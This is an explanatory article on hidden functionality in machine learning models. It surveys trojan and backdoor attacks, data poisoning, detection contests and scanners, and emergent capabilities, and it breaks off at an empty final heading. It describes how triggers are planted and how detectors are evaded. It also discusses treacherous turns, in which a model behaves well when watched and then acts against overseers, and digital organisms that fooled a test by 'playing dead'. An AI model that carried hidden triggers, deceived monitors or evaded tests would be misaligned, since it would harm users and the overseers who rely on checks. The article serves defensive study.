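# Hidden model functionality: trojans and unexpected emergent capabilities as a safety problem

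## What hidden model functionality is, and why trojans and emergent capabilities were joined

Hidden model functionality is a problem area in machine learning safety that concerns things a trained model can do without its developers and users knowing. A model's behavior comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model does well on example data. No programmer writes these numbers, and people can learn very little by reading them. Engineers therefore check a model by trying inputs and looking at the outputs, but this doesn't show what the model would do on inputs nobody tried.

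The term "hidden model functionality" comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, and covers both trojans and emergent capabilities. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is behavior that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. An *emergent capability* is an ability that larger or later models have and smaller or earlier ones lack, although nobody directly trained the models for it. Both can go unnoticed when a model is tested, and Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped that practice in finding planted behavior would also help people find hidden functionality that nobody planted.

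### Behavior that someone planted

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate trojans with a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. The system behaves correctly for almost everyone, but during training an attacker taught it to respond to a specific piece of jewelry, and the attacker can now get in by wearing it.

An *adversarial example* can get a person through the same door by other means. It is an input that someone crafts after training, at test time, to exploit a mistake the model already makes. The author of a trojan acts earlier and puts the mistake there. Two pairs of glasses bring out what this changes. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, generated patterns for eyeglass frames, printed them, and fooled a face recognizer that nobody had tampered with, so that the wearer could escape recognition or pass for someone else. Their frames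 had to fit the model's weaknesses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, could use an ordinary pair of reading glasses, because they had taught the model to respond to it; a different pair did nothing. (Hendrycks and colleagues cite the printed frames for their jewelry example, though the reading glasses fit it better.)

*Data poisoning* means planting a trojan by adding chosen examples to the data a model trains on. The attacker needs few of them. In a training set of around 600,000 images, Chen and colleagues needed about 50 doctored ones to make the model misidentify more than 90% of inputs containing a particular pattern as a person the attacker had picked. They assumed the attacker knew neither the model's design nor the rest of the data.

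The work that started this line of research is *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). It considers a customer who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The customer specifies the network's architecture $F$, receives trained weights $\Theta$, and accepts them only if accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold $a^*$. A dishonest trainer wants weights $\Theta^{adv}$ that meet two conditions. They must pass the customer's test:

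$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

And on every input $x$ that carries the trigger, written $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$, they must yield a label $l(x)$ that the attacker picked and that an honestly trained network, with weights $\Theta^*$, would not give:

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The customer's validation set contains no triggers, so a good score on it is no evidence of whether the second condition holds.

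An attacker could easily meet both conditions with two networks, one that does the job and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the customer ordered a single network, so one set of weights has to do both. Gu and colleagues found that training on poisoned data was enough to produce such weights. They trained a network on handwritten digits to classify any digit marked with a bright pixel or small pattern in the corner as the next digit up. It did so for more than 99% of marked images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data.

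They next trained a network on road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Retraining did not remove the trojan. After the network was retrained on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. The sticker lowered the accuracy of a trojan-free network retrained the same way by only about two and a half points. Other kinds of trigger also work. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced a face-recognition trojan triggered by sunglasses, which had 97.8% accuracy on clean inputs and succeeded on every input with the trigger.

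Gu and colleagues expected that a cure for adversarial examples would not also cure trojans. They regard adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a trojan relies on what neural networks are built to do, which is to detect some property of an input and treat that input specially. *Neural Trojans*, also from 2017, drew the same distinction by defining a trojan as malicious hidden functionality that a network's vendor builds into it.

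By 2021, an attacker could plant a trojan without having a customer to supply with a model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train on unchecked data scraped from the web, so anyone can upload a few poisoned images to Flickr, code snippets to GitHub or sentences to Twitter and wait for a future model to train on them. Many products also derive from one upstream model, and a trojan in that model could spread to all of them. They worry most about language models and about agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. In an agent, a trigger might set off "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions", while in an image classifier it would only produce a wrong label.

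For defense, they suggest better trojan detectors, ways to remove trojans from a model or spot poisoned data, and methods that also work on trojans an attacker wrote into the weights by hand. Because new attacks keep appearing, they want researchers to compete as both attackers and auditors, with each side adapting to the other (researchers have since held trojan detection contests). They add that such a contest could be a basis for the search for hidden functionality in general, which includes unexpected emergent capabilities.

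### Abilities that nobody planted

Early models posed no such puzzle, since a network trained on handwritten digits can do little besides classify them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large models are different, and they offer four cases, which are more varied than the word "emergent" suggests.

The best-known example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave versions of different sizes a few worked examples and then 2,000 new problems of each type. The full model, with 175 billion parameters (roughly, weights), got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion, solved two-digit problems about half the time and every other type less than 10% of the time. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic. A search of the training data found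 only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and the model's errors included failing to carry a one, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On its own test of simple addition and subtraction, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found perfect scores for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fewer than the GPT-3 version that had failed half the time. The jump may also be partly due to how the ability is measured, though this is disputed. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on the correct answer, a penalty for giving it low probability, fell smoothly as models grew.

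The next case is a jump during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the division problems modulo 97, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. It answered the training problems almost perfectly before 1,000 steps. On the held-out problems, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Someone who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized a table. The effect depends on the setup. Power and colleagues saw it mostly when the training data was barely sufficient, and in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) could remove it from similar tasks and induce it on images, language and molecules. These results show that a sudden late gain can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one happens in large models.

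In the third case, a model had an ability from the start that users found only later. OpenAI released CLIP, a model for picking the caption that best fits an image, on January 5, 2021. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a blog post from that year, nothing about the release suggested a use in making art, yet within a day people were using CLIP to steer image generators. Several months later, they found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" (a video game engine) to a request made the pictures look far more realistic. CLIP's weights had not changed since January. Its training data had presumably included many game images with that caption.

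The last case Hendrycks and colleagues use comes from outside machine learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researcher, Ofria, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. After every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating, "playing dead". Ofria then randomized the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking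 replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment.

Selection alone produced this evasion, since the organisms had no plans and no notion of an overseer. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example to suggest that training that rewards human approval might likewise favor deception in an advanced model, even without malice. The behavior also resembles a trojan in that a particular input, the test, triggers it, although nobody planted it.

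### What the agenda asks for

The requests in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* come down to these:

- Detect hidden functionality in finished models, trojans included.
- Foresee capabilities, by extrapolating from existing models or by predicting what a model can do from its weights alone, which might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.
- Screen for hazards. Large research groups should scan their models against a growing set of tests, for instance for whether a model will run malicious code that a user supplies, or write convincing falsehoods on any topic.
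- Remove what the screening finds, either by training so that the model never acquires the ability or by making it forget.

The last request comes with a warning that, after removal, it may be hard to tell whether a capability is "truly absent and not merely obfuscated or just removed partially". Checking that removal worked therefore requires a way to detect hidden capabilities.

Nobody knows beforehand what an unplanted flaw looks like, or whether a given model has one. If a scanner finds nothing in a new model, its developers can't tell whether the model is clean or the scanner missed a flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues write that detection methods "will require validation to ensure they are sufficiently sensitive", and that researchers can validate them by implanting hidden functionality themselves. Because the researchers know where they planted the flaw, they can count how often a scanner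 misses it, compare scanners, and improve them.

This argument assumes only that a scanner's record on planted flaws is some evidence of how well it finds others, not that trojans and emergent capabilities are the same sort of thing. A scanner that misses even crude planted flaws probably shouldn't be trusted, but one that catches them all may have learned only to recognize the ways people tend to plant them. The argument applies poorly to GPT-3's arithmetic and to grokking, because the smaller or earlier model lacked the ability and no scan of that model could have found it. It applies best when a finished system already contains the behavior and the right input triggers it, as with the Unreal Engine phrase.

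### The motive the paper left implicit

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues give hidden model functionality their top mark for importance, which they reserve for problems whose solution would reduce "risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes". Hendrycks explained this wording in a comment for *Alignment Newsletter* 167, a digest of research on AI alignment. Because the paper addressed the wider machine learning community, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid needless dismissal by leaving existential risks (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) implicit or writing "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks added that work on hidden functionality helps avoid treacherous turns, and that trojans are a potentially useful related problem because they involve "latent but potential sharp changes in behavior".

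In a *treacherous turn*, a model behaves well while it is weak or being watched, then acts against its overseers when it can. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) could discuss this risk directly in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* because they were writing for readers who already worried about such things. They describe models that deceive people about their plans and carry them out "once humans are no longer able to course-correct". In their account, trojan research aims to find the hidden functionality that could cause this, and finding it beforehand would prevent several kinds of failure. They also had practical reasons to support the field. It was five years old, had benchmarks for measuring progress, and seemed unlikely to make models more capable as a side effect. Few people associated it with safety, so its direction could still be influenced.

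By then the claim had become stronger. Validating a scanner requires only a flaw whose location is known, but the argument from treacherous turns requires trojaned and treacherous models to be similar. Both behave normally in almost all situations and change abruptly when some condition is met. They may still differ internally, where many detectors have to search. Hendrycks and Woodside include this doubt in a short list of criticisms.

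Researchers have since disagreed about each step of this reasoning. They dispute whether anyone can reliably find a planted trojan without knowing its trigger. If nobody can, finding subtler flaws seems unlikely. They also dispute whether developers can predict a dangerous capability, or at least find it before release, and whether a deliberately planted trojan resembles anything a treacherous model would hide.

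## Can a planted trojan be found without knowing its trigger?

Optimists about trojan detection argue that training a network to react to a trigger must change it somewhere in a way that a good enough detector will find. Pessimists answer that a competent attacker who knows the published detectors can build a trojan that evades them. In contests, entrants have been very good at telling trojaned networks from clean ones, but poor at working out exactly what triggers the trojan.

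### Searching for a shortcut

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search method for image classifiers that many later detectors build on. The defender needs the network and some correctly labeled clean images. The method relies on a trigger giving the network a shortcut. In a network without a trojan, a single fixed alteration normally has to cover much of the picture to make every road sign be classified as a speed limit sign, but in the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues, a yellow square was enough. So if a very small alteration makes a network assign every image to one class, someone may have planted a trojan.

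The method describes an alteration by a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the replacement colors. Applied to an image $x$, they give an altered image $A(x,m,\Delta)$ whose value at pixel $(i,j)$ and color channel $c$ is

$$(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. The defender then picks a class $y_t$, treats it as the attacker's possible target, and searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

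$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is a penalty for any answer other than $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which penalizes large alterations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to $\ell$. The result is roughly the smallest alteration that makes the network answer $y_t$ for nearly every image.

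The defender repeats this for every class and checks whether one mask is abnormally small. Suppose a network with ten classes yields masks of size 30, 90, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110 (invented numbers). The median is 99. The distances from the median are 69, 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

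$$\frac{|30-99|}{1.4826 \times 5} \approx 9.3$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is small and its index exceeds 2, so the mask of size 30 stands out clearly, while the next smallest, of size 90, scores only 1.2. Medians are useful here because one extreme value hardly moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 30 would have scored below 3 because it would have inflated the spread it was measured against.

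A flagged class shows which answer the attacker wanted, and its mask and pattern approximate the trigger. This depends on the trigger being small, working on almost any image, and leading to one class or a few. A faint pattern spread over the whole image violates the size assumption. The search must also run once for every possible output. That is manageable for a few dozen road signs, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step, and its outputs can be any length.

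### Two contests

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest to build better trojan detectors. For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with trojans meant to be harder to detect than the standard kind. They gave entrants a third of the networks, labeled as trojaned or clean, and ranked their detectors on another third whose labels they withheld. The ranking used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. In other tracks, entrants knew the networks were trojaned and had to identify the target class or the position of the trigger.

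| Task | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the target class (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger in the image (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detect trojans that an entrant built to evade detectors (AUROC) | 60.3% | 100% |

In one track of the competition, entrants tried to build trojans that known detectors would miss, and against one method those detectors did little better than chance. The organizers used that method to make a new set of networks for the final round, and two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still find trojans that existing detectors miss.

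The winner of the detection track computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a simple regression on them. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, since a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and they take it as a sign that it may be hard to plant a trojan without changing the weights in a noticeable way. This is the best evidence that trojans can be found without their triggers. But the regression worked only because the entrants had hundreds of labeled examples each of trojaned and clean networks. Nobody has such examples for a single large language model, because there are no other models that the same attacker trojaned in the same way. The defenders in the final round also faced an attack that could no longer change in response to their methods.

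The next year's contest used language models and required entrants to find the actual triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by a team that won one of the tracks, reports that the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing that made the model write a command that would damage a computer. Entrants were given the original model, the trojaned one, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

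The leading teams used a search that starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the desired output more likely. In the official scoring, Straznickas and colleagues forced 97% of the desired outputs from one model size and 98% from the other. But no team scored above 17% on recall when the organizers compared the entrants' triggers with the planted ones. Random text scores about 14–16% because it shares some tokens with the true triggers by chance.

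The gap arises because far more inputs can force an output than were planted. With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs, and some of them force the output by accident. Nothing in a search that scores inputs only by the output favors the ten planted ones, and the accidental ones may even score higher. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at the planted triggers of the smaller model and found that only about a third were local optima, meaning that no swap the search tried made the output more likely. From the rest, the search moved to a string that forced the output more strongly.

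Accidental triggers are adversarial examples, and models without trojans have them too. The same kind of search worked in the contest's other task, which was to elicit misbehavior from safety-trained models without trojans. So a string that forces a bad output is weak evidence of a trojan. In *Neural Cleanse*, the size of the alteration separates planted triggers from accidental ones, but nobody in the 2023 contest found a measure that did the same for text. Straznickas and colleagues think that telling whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than finding the trigger, but the contest didn't test this. They also note that a real defender would usually lack the list of outputs, the sample triggers and the original model.

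### What cryptography rules out

The pessimists also have a theorem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings no efficient detector can exist. "Undetectable" has the meaning that cryptographers give such words. Let $D$ be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time and outputs 1 when it reports a trojan. A trojan is undetectable if, for every such test,

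$$\big|\Pr[D(h_{trojan})=1] - \Pr[D(h_{clean})=1]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $h_{trojan}$ and $h_{clean}$ are the two models and the right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as $\lambda$, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key, grows. In other words, the test raises the alarm equally often on both.

The proof applies to any model if the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trojan responds to inputs that carry a valid signature, so a defender who found a trigger would have forged a signature. A defender who can read the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for a defender who has the weights and the training data. In this case, the attacker runs the prescribed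 training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws.

Both results assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers widely trust assumptions of this sort but have not proved them. The stronger result also covers only learning over random features, a family of methods in which part of the model stays random and training adjusts the rest. Developers don't train large language models this way. If the assumptions hold, the theorem shows that some trojans can evade every practical detector, but it doesn't establish whether the trojans attackers are likely to plant can do so.

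Most of the attacks described so far work by data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot supply this kind of protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on inputs labeled according to $V$. If the attack works, checking whether the model misbehaves on $x$ computes $V(x)$ nearly correctly, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every trojan that worked.

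This proof assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a trojan is present. Neither proof shows whether a defender who has never seen the trigger can find a trojan planted by data poisoning alone.

### Detection in practice

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years studying how to detect trojans in practice through a program called TrojAI, which started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the teams converged on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, as the 2022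 winner did. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare with, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that acts as a trigger, as *Neural Cleanse* does. It takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially on the larger models.

The detectors' performance often depended on the conditions they were tuned for. Many still worked when the model architecture changed but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Adapting a technique from images to language took a lot of new work. The teams also made some progress without large sets of reference models. One of the more successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looks for statistical discrepancies between the students and that model.

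In one round on language models, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUROC on a test set whose trojans all fired more than 95% of the time. On trojans that fired less reliably, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. This comparison used only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question answering, the detectors' scores fell very little on weaker trojans. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so a perfect score on reliable trojans is less reassuring than it looks. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis", and their program did not cover models above about seven billion parameters.

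Detectors in TrojAI also repeatedly flagged trojans that nobody had planted. Clean models learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these just like a planted trigger. These detections are false alarms for someone who wants to know whether a model has been sabotaged, but they partly support the hope of Hendrycks and colleagues that tools built to find planted flaws would also find unplanted ones. However, these shortcuts are much simpler than a concealed plan.

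Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trojan in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trojan made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. If a near-constant number is enough, larger training sets don't make models harder to poison, and the poisoned documents become a smaller share of the data that someone would have to check.

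Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cite that result among their reasons for building a scanner at Microsoft that examines the finished model instead. It avoids the hopeless search through all possible text by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Language models memorize some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trojaned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

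1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The model often produces pieces of its training data.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores each fragment for trigger-like effects.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring fragments and tests whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

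The score of a fragment $x$ is an average over the set of prompts $P$, and a low value is suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each effect counts. $L_{attn}$ is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{ent}$ is low when the output becomes less random, as happens when a trigger leads to one fixed reply. $L_{div}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

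The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a trojan that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a trojan that makes the model write insecure code. Both trojan designs come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of trojans that survive safety training. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 clean models about one time in twenty. On a public repository where nearly all models are clean, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real detections.

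Accidental triggers, which ruined the recall scores in 2023, are less of a problem here. Bullwinkel and colleagues only need a fragment that works, and they found that parts of a trigger often set off the trojan. In their smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a blog post by a participant in the trading firm's public puzzle, reports that the planted trigger in the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but that general mentions of pi often worked too. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond more narrowly.

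Their test models were also easy cases in one respect. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the poison, so in the fixed-sentence models the same trigger appeared in about 1,300 of 2,600 examples. The tests don't show whether a model would leak a trigger from 250 documents scattered among billions of words. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the trojan has a fixed output, and should be one defense among several.

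Some defenders can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer back to the model as its next input, so that the conversation drifted toward the data used in fine-tuning. Starting from twenty everyday prompts per model, such as a request for a joke, they exposed trojans in five of six models. Any one prompt succeeded only 19.2% of the time, but 92% of the alarms were correct. Repeating the same prompt without the loop worked for only one of the 120 prompt-model combinations. However, these trojans produced openly malicious strings, and a subtler trojan would be harder to recognize.

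If a suspect model is a modified version of a public one, the defender can compare the two. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on a model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method translates the difference between the two sets of weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that gave away the hidden behavior was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a defender would have to recognize it. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. A related method meant to find the trigger ranked it just as high in these harmless models, which had also learned to notice it, so a high rank doesn't prove that a model contains a trojan.

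Petrowitsch and colleagues then modified the trojans to hide them. One change defeated the methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, but left the best weight comparison mostly unaffected. Other changes hid the trojan from the weight comparisons but not from the other methods. No single method withstood both kinds of change. A defender can run several methods at once, but an attacker may also be able to combine the changes.

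## Can dangerous capabilities be foreseen, or found before release?

A trojan detector searches for something already in the weights, so it can't reveal an ability that only the next, larger model will have. Developers have to predict such an ability before training that model or test for it before release. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how well such abilities can be predicted. Testing can also miss an ability, because a model can fail a test of something it is able to do.

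### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. As developers add parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions, loss falls so regularly that they can calculate much of the curve in advance. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that particular abilities are harder to predict, much as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season. Their examples include GPT-3's jump in arithmetic and the exam results of Gopher, a DeepMind model. Gopher did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam at every size below 6 billion parameters, then scored 60% at 280 billion.

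Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and gave the standard definition, which counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. In one of their cases, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning in context when it saw a single worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

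Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, with constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$. The chance $p$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly too:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-L(N)}$$

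If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, the model's score is about $p^{10}$. Counting wrong tokens instead gives an average of $10(1-p)$ per answer.

| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
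| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy on single tokens rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the share of perfect answers rises more than eightfold. Small models look even worse than they are. At $p=0.5$, a model gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so a test with a few hundred questions will probably record a score of zero. (The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but found that the approximation matches the published curves well.)

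Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size, and when they used more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed".

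That goes further than the evidence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. All three improved markedly only once the model's overall loss had fallen below a threshold.

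Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right, the jumps still matter for safety, because harm usually depends on completing a whole task. A ten-step attack on a computer system that fails at step seven does little damage, so an attacker cares about the middle column of the table, which does jump. The smooth curve underneath can give warning only if someone has thought of the task, can score partial progress on it, and has measured several smaller models before training the large one. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

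### Sudden learning in small models

Researchers have recently looked inside models for the moment when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. They took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After a text that ran from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, the model should write 9.

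The probability of the correct token stayed very small for a long time, then jumped between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. When this happened varied with the starting weights. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

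Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention, the part of a transformer (the usual design for language models) that sets how much each earlier token counts toward the next prediction. Just before the leap, the relevant attention heads, the units that do this weighing, spread their attention almost evenly. Just after it, some attended to the previous token and others to the token that should be copied. When the researchers inserted the later attention patterns for 16 heads into the earlier version of the model, they closed most of the performance gap between the two versions.

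This may reconcile some of the smooth curves with the sharp ones. If larger models are more likely to learn an ability, the average over many training runs will rise gradually with size, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A company that trains one very large model gets a single run, and it can't tell from the average whether that model will have the ability.

Measurements inside a model may still give warning of a sudden jump in capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to copy a repeated sequence. Copying relies on a simpler component that attends to the previous token and forms earlier. The models developed this component in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would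 be a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new models. The 300-step window it predicted contained the jump in all 10 models with a wider network and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between component and ability, which made a fixed number of steps useless. A proportional rule, in which the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the component did, held in five more models. The original rule also gave false alarms in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for its own sake, because the component appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented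 from learning to copy. Requiring early signs of copying behavior as well removed these false alarms.

The result covers one ability in two-layer networks, and researchers already knew which component to watch. Howe points out that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. For example, no one yet knows which component would precede the ability to plan a cyberattack. Howe also notes that a frontier developer has neither thirty copies of its training run nor a set of runs in which the ability cannot form.

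### The forecasting record

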